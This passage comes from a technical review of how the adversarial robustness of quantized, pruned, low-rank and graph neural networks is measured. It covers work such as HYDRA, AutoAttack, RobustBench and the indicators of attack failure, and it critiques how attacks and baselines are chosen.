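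Transfer described as "poor" can still be very damaging. The BIM examples cut the accuracy of Bernhard and colleagues' four-bit network from 88% to 26%, even though its gradients were nearly perpendicular to those of the original network. A developer therefore could not rely on quantization to stop an attacker who had the original network.

In the other direction, there was almost no transfer. BIM examples made on the fully binary network left the full-precision one with 88% accuracy, one point below its clean score. But BIM had also failed on most images against the binary network itself, so this result doesn't show whether successful examples would transfer.

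Bernhard and colleagues tried to use the weak transfer of adversarial examples as a defence. Their system combines a full-precision network with four quantized ones and answers only when enough of them agree (four of the five for CIFAR-10). It answered on 87% of clean images and classified 90% of those correctly. It rejected or correctly classified 60% of the adversarial examples they made on the full-precision network with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They concede that the system is useless against an attacker who knows how it works. EMPIR, another mixed-precision ensemble, failed against such an attacker.

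### Differences other than precision

Several differences besides precision affect comparisons between a quantized network and its full-precision twin, and clean accuracy is the easiest to overlook. Lin and colleagues' two-bit ReLU6 network kept 48.90% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 50.51% for its twin, but its clean accuracy was also lower. Dividing each figure by clean accuracy reverses the order, giving 61.9% for the quantized network and 60.5% for the twin. Accuracy under attack matters to someone choosing a network to deploy, while the ratio comes closer to measuring what rounding does to images the network can already classify.

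The activation function can matter more than the rounding. The tanh and ReLU6 networks had the same number of bits and the same kind of adversarial training, but their scores differed by 22 points under white-box attack and only two under black-box attack. A tester who compared the tanh network with a full-precision ReLU network would have attributed the effect of tanh to quantization.

Giving both networks the same training may not make the comparison fair. Galloway and colleagues found that a binary network may never learn the task if adversarial training starts too early, but if it starts late, the weights have mostly stopped changing sign. In Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy varied by almost three points between binarization methods, while the gap to the full-precision network was five to eight points.

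Bit width limits how far any of these results apply. In Bernhard and colleagues' tests, accuracy under BIM was 66% with one-bit activations and 6% with two-bit ones. Galloway and colleagues and Gupta and Ajanthan studied only binary networks, and Lin and colleagues tested nothing above five bits. Common software for phones and microcontrollers rounds networks to eight bits after training, whereas all four groups trained their networks with the rounding in place. An eight-bit network rounded after training should stay much closer to its full-precision original than any of the networks they tested.

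## Comparing pruned, low-rank and graph models

Permanent pruning and low-rank factorization leave gradients usable, unlike stochastic activation pruning and k-winners-take-all, which reselect the activations to drop each time the network runs. Misleading comparisons of pruned or low-rank networks are therefore more likely to result from a weak attack or an unsuitable baseline than from unusable gradients.

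### The claim that sparse networks are more robust

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that moderate pruning makes a network more robust and excessive pruning makes it less so. They began with a linear classifier that labels an input $x$ by the sign of $w^{\top}x$. The worst $L_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ shifts this score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The $L_2$ distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w^{\top}x| / \|w\|_2$.

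The weight vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 2, so inputs with the same score are equally far from the boundary in $L_2$. However, an $L_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $4\epsilon$ with the first vector and only $2\epsilon$ with the second. Sparsity can therefore help a linear classifier against $L_\infty$ attacks without helping it against $L_2$ attacks.

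For deep networks, Guo and colleagues used the fact that the smallest input change that can alter a prediction is at least the margin (the gap between the top two class scores) divided by a Lipschitz constant. They proved that an upper bound on the average Lipschitz constant falls as more weights are randomly deleted. But the proof leaves out the margin, which pruning may also reduce. Halving every weight in the last layer, for instance, halves both the margin and the Lipschitz constant without making the network more robust.

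The evidence for deep networks is therefore experimental. Guo and colleagues removed the smallest weights from MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in rounds, retraining after each round. They tested the networks with four attacks. The two $L_\infty$ attacks, FGSM and FGSM with a random start, take only one gradient step. The other two were Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary.

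In a separate test, they penalised large activations in a small MNIST network. As the share of inactive units before the last layer rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. With 95% inactive, it fell to 21.0%. The average change that DeepFool needed also rose, from 1.32 to 1.59, then fell to 1.14. Clean accuracy stayed close to 98% throughout, so it can't explain the differences.

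The two measures gave opposite results on an MNIST network that another project had pruned by 98%. Its accuracy under FGSM was higher than that of its dense (unpruned) counterpart (38.2% compared with 26.6%), but the average change needed to fool it with DeepFool was smaller (1.11 compared with 1.39). The pruned network may be more robust in $L_\infty$ and less robust in $L_2$, or FGSM's single step may have worked less well on it. None of these networks had adversarial training, and Lin and colleagues' tests showed how far FGSM can overstate the robustness of such a network.

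The distances are better evidence, though not conclusive. DeepFool failed on some images with the larger CIFAR-10 networks, even though it can change an image by any amount. Guo and colleagues showed that some sparse networks are harder to fool with these four attacks, but not that the networks resist a strong $L_\infty$ attack.

### Pruning with a robust objective

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, started from adversarially trained networks and asked how much robustness survives pruning. The usual method deletes the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. HYDRA instead searches for the mask $m$ of zeros and ones that gives the lowest loss on adversarial examples:

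$$\hat{m} = \underset{m \in \{0,1\}^N,\ \|m\|_0 \leq k}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta \odot m,\ x,\ y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ holds the $N$ trained weights, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, and $k$ is the number of weights to keep. There are too many masks to try them all, so HYDRA gives each weight an importance score. It runs the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring weights, updates all the scores by gradient descent, and then retrains the weights it keeps.

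Sehwag and colleagues tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, a much stronger attack than FGSM. These are their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under PGD second:

| Weights removed | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% / 51.9% | 82.7% / 51.9% |
| 90% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
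| 99% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

HYDRA loses less robustness than the usual method, but it still loses some. An exception was SVHN, where removing 90% of the weights from a wider network raised its accuracy under PGD from 60.1% to 62.8%. These losses do not directly contradict Guo and colleagues, whose networks had no adversarial training and gained most from moderate sparsity.

Part of the drop in robust accuracy reflects lower clean accuracy. Under PGD, the dense VGG-16 still correctly classified 63% of the images it got right without an attack, compared with 57% for the version with 99% of its weights removed. At the dense network's ratio, the pruned network's robust accuracy would have been 45.9% instead of 41.7%. About six of the ten percentage points it lost therefore correspond to its lower clean accuracy, and the other four to weaker resistance on images it could still classify.

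Stronger attacks reduced these robustness figures by about the same amount for dense and pruned networks. PGD with 100 restarts lowered the dense VGG-16's accuracy by another 0.7 points and the 95% pruned version's by 0.6. AutoAttack lowered the dense network's accuracy from 51.9% to 48.3% and the pruned network's from 48.7% to 44.8%. If pruning had masked the gradients, the pruned network's accuracy should have fallen much more than the dense network's.

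HYDRA also reports that quantizing the pruned networks to eight bits, the width phones commonly use, lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a point each. If the quantization covered activations as well as weights, the measured drop in robust accuracy also depends on how the attack obtained a gradient through the rounding.

### Re-testing the adversarial pruning methods

HYDRA is one of many methods designed to shrink a network while preserving its robustness. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and found 26 that proposed such a method. It classifies each method by when and how it prunes.

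Fifteen of the methods prune after training, as HYDRA does. Six prune before the main training, by searching for a small subnetwork and then usually training it from scratch. Five prune during training and can restore weights they removed earlier. The methods also differ in whether they remove single weights or whole filters, whether they must remove the same share from every layer, and how they choose what to remove. The simplest rule is to remove the smallest weights, while the most common one in the survey is to use some kind of importance score.

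Piras and colleagues also checked how the original papers had measured robustness. All 26 used PGD, but three ran it for fewer than ten steps, a modest minimum. Only nine used AutoAttack according to the text, or ten according to the accompanying table. Many of those ran it on a few selected networks and used PGD for the rest.

For the re-test, the researchers pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with the 11 methods whose code they could run. They removed 90%, 95% or 99% of individual weights, or 50%, 75% or 90% of filters, and ran AutoAttack on the whole test set with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table compares some of the published PGD figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the re-test results.

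| Method and share removed | Published, PGD | Re-tested, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM, 93.75% of weights (re-tested at 90%) | 47.00% | 43.68% | 3.32 |
| RobustBird, 90% of weights | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| TwinRep, 90% of weights | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| FlyingBird, 90% of weights | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| TwinRep, 50% of filters | 48.60% | 45.58% | 3.02 |

Across 17 comparisons on CIFAR-10, the re-tested figure was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower, and 3.9 points lower on average. Piras and colleagues call this overestimation, and some of it surely is, but HYDRA's dense network also lost 3.6 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD. A gap of about four points is therefore normal for adversarially trained networks, pruned or not. The drop for binary networks under Gupta and Ajanthan's scaled attack was far larger.

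Piras and colleagues pruned the networks again instead of attacking the original ones, so the gaps don't measure attack strength alone. They could not reproduce the published results for MAD and RST, falling short by about 5 and 15 points. Their own figures also vary. RobustBird scored higher on ResNet-18 with 95% of the weights removed (44.60%) than with 90% removed (43.35%), so a one-point lead between two methods means little.

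### Baselines, training data and parameter counts

The benchmark uses the same attack for every method, but the methods that prune after training start from different dense networks. After 90% of the weights were removed from ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 45.40% with HARP, which optimizes the share removed from each layer, and 43.68% with RADMM. HARP's dense network had started at 49.48% and RADMM's at 44.42%, so pruning lowered robust accuracy by about four points for HARP and less than one for RADMM. Someone choosing a network to deploy would prefer HARP's, but the comparison doesn't show that HARP preserves robustness better at this level of pruning.

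The same problem appears in HYDRA's results when the training data differ. Sehwag and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images with automatically generated labels, while Piras and colleagues used only the standard training set. Removing 95% of VGG-16's weights lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points with the extra images (48.3% to 44.8%) and by 0.2 points without them (42.78% to 42.61%). The method and architecture were the same, so the measured loss from pruning seems to depend on how robust the dense network was.

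At 99% sparsity, the differences between methods are too large to be noise. On ResNet-18, HARP kept 45.50% and FlyingBird 42.02%, while PwoA fell to 28.95%. HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods above 40% on both architectures. Both choose a separate sparsity for each layer, which Piras and colleagues suspect explains their lead.

They tested that idea by combining the simplest rule, removing the smallest weights, with a low-compute formula for how many weights to remove from each layer. On ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, this raised robust accuracy to 36.98%, from 30.04% when every layer lost the same share of its weights, and beat several of the more elaborate methods. Most of the surveyed papers had not compared their methods with a simple one like this, so their results don't show how much the extra complexity helped.

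Models with the same reported sparsity can also differ in size. Piras and colleagues define sparsity as the share of units removed, whichever unit a method prunes. A layer's weight count is proportional to its inputs times its outputs, so removing 90% of the filters in every layer can remove about 99% of the weights. At a nominal 90% sparsity, a VGG-16 pruned with HARP had 42.83% robust accuracy when single weights were removed and 35.62% when filters were removed. Some of that gap may exist because the filter-pruned network is smaller.

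The ranking also depends on the perturbation bound. Piras and colleagues ran a tuned minimum-distance attack on HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA networks and plotted accuracy against perturbation size. HARP's networks were the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird's typically led in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA's led at larger sizes.

### Which kinds of structure create sensitive directions

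In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why some kinds of structure reduce robustness. They study *compressible* networks, in which a few parts of each layer dominate, so removing the rest would change little. In neuron compressibility, the dominant parts are a few rows of the weight matrix, each feeding one unit. In spectral compressibility, they are a few singular values, which measure how far the layer stretches an input along particular directions. A matrix dominated by a few singular values is close to low-rank.

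Suppose a layer has four singular values of 1. Its overall size, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values), is 2. No input change can grow by a factor of more than 1. If the layer instead has singular values of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the Frobenius norm is still 2, but a change along the first direction doubles in size. An attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on that direction. For a layer $W$ of width $h$, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

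$$\|W\|_2 \leq \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k} \cdot \|W\|_F,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the greatest stretch and $\|W\|_F$ the Frobenius norm. The number of dominant singular values is $k$, and $\epsilon$ is the share of the total that the others contribute. The spread $\beta$ is 0 if the dominant values are all equal and approaches 1 if the smallest of them is tiny compared with the largest. The bound rises as fewer values dominate and as they become more unequal.

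Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower bounds with similar implications, which matters because a higher upper bound alone does not prove that a layer stretches more. Their bound for rows and $L_\infty$ attacks rises when a few rows dominate the matrix, but falls when each row has only a few large weights. This helps to reconcile their theory with that of Guo and colleagues. Scattered sparsity within rows can improve robustness, as in Guo and colleagues' linear example, while concentrating a layer's weight in a few neurons can reduce it.

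To test the theory, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with increasing pressure to be compressible. In a small MNIST network, they held the first layer's Frobenius norm constant so that only the distribution of singular values changed. As the network became more compressible, its accuracy under attack fell sharply and the perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant directions. They found the same pattern in larger image networks, including vision transformers, and after adversarial training.

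They measured robustness mainly with AutoPGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack. For networks without adversarial training, they used a quarter of the standard perturbation bound, since at the full bound almost no accuracy would have remained to compare. They also reported accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Most comparisons use networks before anything is removed, so parameter counts are usually equal too.

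Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The more compressible network never matched the clean or robust accuracy of the unpruned ordinary network, but it kept much more of its accuracy when both were heavily pruned. Which network is more robust therefore depends on how many filters a developer has to remove.

### A low-rank method that claims to keep robustness

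If unequal singular values make a network sensitive, making them more equal should help. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) try this in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, RobustDLRT, stores each weight matrix as $USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is a small $r \times r$ matrix that holds all the singular values. During training it adds the penalty

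$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \left\| S^{\top}S - \alpha^2 I \right\|, \qquad \alpha^2 = \frac{\|S\|^2}{r},$$

which is zero exactly when all the singular values of $S$ are equal. The penalty reduces the layer's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. In one VGG-16 layer, ordinary training gave a condition number of 1.97 and low-rank training without the penalty gave 3.38.

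The penalty addresses only part of the problem that Barsbey and colleagues describe, because it reduces the spread $\beta$ but not the concentration that comes from having few singular values. For a fixed Frobenius norm $F$, the largest of $r$ singular values can't be lower than $F/\sqrt{r}$. A layer with 256 equal values can stretch an input change by a factor of $F/16$, while one with 64 equal values can stretch it by $F/8$. A low-rank network avoids this increase only if training also shrinks its weights overall.

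Schotthöfer and colleagues measured robustness with an $L_2$ version of FGSM and two other attacks, Jitter and Mixup. The table gives accuracy under the FGSM attack at a strength of 0.3. UCM is a set of aerial photographs of land use. The compressed networks had between 73% and 96% fewer parameters.

| Dataset and network | Uncompressed | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG-16 | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
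| UCM, VGG-11 | 39.45% | 28.92% | 32.85% |
| UCM, vision transformer | 89.71% | 62.45% | 69.94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 34.97% | 28.74% | 32.77% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 31.76% | 21.59% | 30.77% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 32.09% | 30.32% | 38.05% |

Low-rank training lowered adversarial accuracy in all six cases, as expected from the compressibility theory, and the penalty recovered some of the loss each time. But the penalised network beat the uncompressed one in only one case and was 20 points behind in another. Clean accuracies were within about a point of each other, so they don't explain the larger gaps. Schotthöfer and colleagues report results for whichever penalty strength performed best, which slightly favours their method.

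The use of FGSM is a more serious weakness, because the attack takes only one step and these networks had no adversarial training. The Mixup results are even harder to trust. On CIFAR-10, increasing Mixup's strength thirtyfold, from 0.025 to 0.75, lowered the penalised VGG-16's accuracy only from 87.62% to 81.26%, while the uncompressed network fell to 16.12%. When accuracy barely changes as an attack's strength increases, the attack is usually failing. Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that the penalty protects against a rescaling step within Mixup, but they did not test this.

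They also count the low-rank network's resistance to transferred examples as a defence. On UCM, the low-rank network without the penalty had 91.81% accuracy on FGSM examples made on the uncompressed VGG-16 at a strength of 0.1, but 72.41% on examples made on the low-rank network itself, so the transfer test was much weaker. Like Bernhard and colleagues' transfer test, it also lacked a second uncompressed network for comparison.

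Barsbey and colleagues' evidence that low rank reduces robustness is therefore stronger than the evidence that RobustDLRT restores it. Testing the same networks with PGD or a minimum-distance attack would largely settle whether RobustDLRT does so.

### Graph models and discrete changes

Graph neural networks are harder to evaluate because their inputs are discrete. They classify each node using the features of the nodes linked to it. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible links, and an attacker has about $10^{50}$ ways to choose ten of them to add or delete.

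A link in a graph is either present or absent, so an attacker can't move it a small distance along a gradient. Attacks usually treat each link as a number between 0 and 1, run gradient ascent on those numbers and then round them. But the search may spread a budget of ten changes over 40 links, changing each by a quarter. The attacker then has to pick ten of those links, and changing them fully may not fool the network even though the 40 partial changes did. As with quantized networks, an attack may therefore fail because of the rounding and not because the model is robust.

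Some graph defences add their own discontinuity. One kind deletes links between nodes with very different features before classification. A deleted link does not affect the output, so it has no gradient, and an attack that ignores this step wastes its budget on links that the defence will remove. Another kind replaces the table of links with a low-rank approximation, which filters out much of the effect of scattered changes. An attacker who knows the defence can choose links that pass the filter or compute gradients through the approximation.

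Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) report in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that almost all published tests of graph defences had used attacks that took no account of the defence. They wrote adaptive attacks for seven popular defences, which worked by cleaning the graph, changing the architecture or changing the training. Most were no more robust than an undefended graph network, or only marginally more. The undefended network is the baseline here, as the full-precision twin is in quantization studies, and without it a defence could have looked useful even under heavy attack.

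Mujkanovic and colleagues also collected the altered graphs from their attacks so that others could try them on new models. Like any fixed attack set, these graphs can expose a vulnerable model but can't show that a model is robust.

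## Standard attack suites and failure checks

When testers choose their own attacks, their published results are hard to compare, and a poorly chosen setting can weaken an attack unnoticed. A standard suite such as AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without tuning, removes these choices. It can still fail on a particular network, so testers also need ways to tell a failed attack from a robust network.

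### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced many unreliable robustness figures to PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and the habit of using PGD alone. They chose the four attacks to correct these problems.

The first attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation bound and can be halved at fixed checkpoints, which fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. APGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the allowed region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

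The second attack is APGD with a different loss. Cross-entropy gradients vanish when a network is very confident, as in binary networks with large logits. Croce and Hein therefore wrote a loss that doesn't depend on the size of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, $w$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the true class has a logit of 20 and the next two classes have 10 and 0, the loss is −10/20, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, which aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

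FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, and it sometimes works on networks that mask their gradients. Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table shows the accuracy of four networks from Croce and Hein's study under each attack. The last column gives the accuracy that each network's designers had reported.

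| Dataset and clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Per-image worst case | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| MNIST, 99.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% | 97.35% |

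On the first network, changing only the loss raised the attack's success rate from near zero to 100%. Square Attack was weak on two of the CIFAR-10 networks but was the strongest of the four attacks on the MNIST network.

### The re-test of more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, mostly from recent papers at leading conferences. For 48 of them, the robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

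They also tested nine randomized networks, averaging 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can undo the error. All nine networks scored below their reported figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four attacks. It improved on the reported figure for 45 of the 49 deterministic networks and was always less than 12 points behind the best attack. With cross-entropy, APGD was as much as 89 points behind. Most of the original papers used PGD or a weaker attack, usually with cross-entropy, so a poor choice of loss probably explains many of the exaggerated figures.

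Several designers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model. The networks they tested may therefore come from better-documented work than average.

### A fixed set as a minimum test

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Adversarial Frontiers*. RobustBench's organisers also accept adaptive attacks. If one of these gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the network's best known robust accuracy.

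The main objection to this arrangement is that AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, call the approach inherently limited because Croce and Hein chose the attacks without knowledge of the defence. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all networks and of networks with dummy classes. Publishing the suite also creates a selection effect, because designers can run it during development and keep whichever version of a defence scores best. Some of those versions may score well only because these four attacks are poorly suited to them.

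*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. This figure is second-hand and doesn't show the size of the improvements. Many small improvements would matter less than one large one, as with dummy classes, where the score fell by half.

Croce and Hein reply that they offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test. A high score allows a rough comparison with other networks given the same test, but it is not enough to support a claim of robustness. Yao and colleagues' own results partly support this defence. For 14 of the 24 networks they tested, a search designed to outdo AutoAttack found attacks that were only slightly stronger or about as strong.

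### Does AutoAttack suit quantized layers?

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, and they fail on a model with a rounding step if the software returns the step's true derivative, which is zero. The published score would then come only from the black-box Square Attack. On Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binary ResNet-18, Square Attack was much weaker than a repaired gradient attack.

Many quantized networks include a straight-through estimator because quantization-aware training needs one, and AutoAttack can use its gradients. The same network could therefore receive different robustness scores depending on whether the tester attacks the training version or the version exported for a device.

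Even with an estimator, APGD may reduce its step size too soon. With approximate gradients, more steps fail to raise the loss, which causes APGD to halve its step size. But an attack on rounded values may need large steps to cross the rounding thresholds. Croce and Hein saw a similar effect when they compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 35 networks with the DLR loss and 32 with cross-entropy. Most of the networks where it did worse had masked gradients, and the best step size for them was the largest one tested, twice the perturbation bound.

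The DLR loss suits quantized networks because large logits don't affect it. A similar loss was enough to break Gupta and Ajanthan's binary-weight ResNet-18, so AutoAttack would probably have measured that model's robustness correctly. AutoAttack's assumptions hold better for quantized weights than for quantized activations.

RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding networks whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, and gives quantized inputs as an example. This keeps misleading scores off the leaderboard, but the leaderboard therefore doesn't measure how robust such networks are.

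### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues listed several patterns that suggest gradient masking. Gomes turned some of them into a checklist and applied it to 25 CIFAR-10 networks.

*More steps should not weaken an attack.* A longer run with the same settings passes through every point of the shorter one, so an attack that keeps its best result can't do worse. If one-step FGSM beats PGD, as it beat the similar BIM attack in EMPIR's tests, the iterative attack has probably got stuck. A wider perturbation bound should not weaken an attack either, because it allows every change that a narrower one does. One of Gomes's networks, trained on FGSM examples, had 77.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, which shows that the attack was not working properly.

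*Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones.* An attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. Gomes compared PGD with SPSA, which needs no gradients. This check can miss a failure if the black-box attack is weak. A network trained with gradient clipping passed, with 41.0% accuracy under SPSA and 11.5% under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

*An unbounded attack should reduce the model's accuracy to 0%.* With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack has failed to find errors that certainly exist. Pure rounding fails this check because its gradient is zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixels at all, however large a change is allowed.

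*The loss should rise during the attack.* A flat loss suggests a zero gradient, and a loss that jumps about suggests an erratic gradient. A loss that rises and then levels off may not have reached its maximum. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often levelled off after a few steps at a value well below what APGD reached. Even if the loss rises, the attack may be maximizing the wrong loss, as it was for the networks with dummy classes.

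Once an attack works, its loss curves are a poor guide to how robust the network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 clothing pictures for each of several small networks. Networks adversarially trained at bounds of 0.1 and 0.2 had similar average loss curves and similar gradient agreement between consecutive steps, even though their robust accuracies were quite different. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks more clearly. Durgule used one small architecture and an easy dataset, so the pattern may not hold for larger networks.

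The checks can disagree about the same network. These are some of Gomes's results, with a bound of 8/255 except where the column gives another:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unbounded | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| HYDRA (pruned) | 64.5% | 58.5% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 54.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
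| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

Feature Scatter, a published form of adversarial training, passes the unbounded check, with accuracy falling to 0.0%. PGD also lowers accuracy more than FGSM, as expected. But AutoAttack lowers it by another 28.5 points, and doubling the bound lowers accuracy under PGD by only six points, compared with 27.5 for HYDRA. Evidently, following the network's gradients leads to errors when distance is unlimited but misses the nearby ones.

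The SPSA and PGD results are too close for the comparison to be informative. Accuracy was 67.0% under SPSA and 67.5% under PGD. The figures move in steps of half a point or more, which suggests that Gomes used at most a few hundred images, so the gap could come from a single image.

### Indicators of attack failure

The checks above compare accuracy figures from whole test sets. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) test the attack itself for six specific faults, most of them image by image.

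| Fault | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken gradients | The gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradients | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, under tiny random changes to the image | EOT |
| Faulty attack code | The attack found an adversarial example but returned something else | Keep the best point |
| Attack stopped too early | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
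| Attack not adapted to the defence | The example fools the substitute model but not the real one | A better substitute or loss |
| Attack stuck in a flat region | Even an unbounded attack fails | A different loss |

The fourth indicator divides the improvement in the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, using the best loss found up to each step:

$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\right|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}.$$

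Pintor and colleagues flag an attack if $D$ is at least 1%. If the loss improved by 4 in total and by 0.1 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 2.5%, so the attack needed more time.

The third fault was new and affected PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). PGD returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the network. Similarly, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when the tester attacks the network directly, but in transfer tests it leads the tester to overestimate robustness. For example, if AutoAttack fails on half the test images for a full-precision network, half the images then used to test the quantized version are clean.

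Running the checks in this order saves computing time. Before running any attack, the tester checks a small sample of images for the first two faults and fixes any that appear. After the full run, the tester checks for the next three faults and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails without an explanation, the tester finishes by running the unbounded attack on a small sample.

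For a quantized network, the first indicator detects a gradient that is simply zero, but the second would probably miss it. Pintor and colleagues' random changes have an $L_2$ size of at most 0.001, spread over all the pixels. With 16 evenly spaced levels and evenly spread pixel values, these changes would move, on average, fewer than one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to another level, so the loss would look perfectly stable. If the tester uses a straight-through estimator, the gradient is no longer zero, and the first indicator is not triggered even if the estimate is misleading. The fifth indicator is then the useful one, provided the attack runs on a smooth substitute whose outputs can be compared with those of the real network.

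Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences in this way. They also examined six robust classifiers from a widely used benchmark and concluded that the classifiers' published figures might be unreliable. They warn that passing every check doesn't prove a network is robust, just as passing software tests doesn't prove a program has no bugs.

Talluri proposes screening for gradient masking even earlier, before running any computationally intensive attack, and reports that 92% of the flagged configurations did mask their gradients. That figure doesn't account for the masked configurations that the screen missed, which testers most need to know about.

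### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Nasr and colleagues similarly describe the established practice for images, in which a person writes the attack code and a computer runs it.

Yao and colleagues challenged part of this conclusion. They noticed that specialists tend to reuse the same techniques, so they collected these as building blocks and wrote a program, A³, to search for good combinations. The blocks include eight attack algorithms with their settings and a range of loss functions. To make a network easier to attack, A³ can also remove a layer or apply BPDA with the identity function or a small trained network as the substitute.

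The search has two stages:

1. It tries BPDA and layer removal at every possible place in the network, using APGD to see which change helps most. The altered network only generates candidate images, and A³ checks each candidate on the real one.
2. It builds a sequence of attacks. It looks for the attack that fools the network on the most images, sets those images aside, and searches again for the attack that works best on the rest. To save time it tries many attacks on a few images first, keeps the best quarter, and doubles the number of images.

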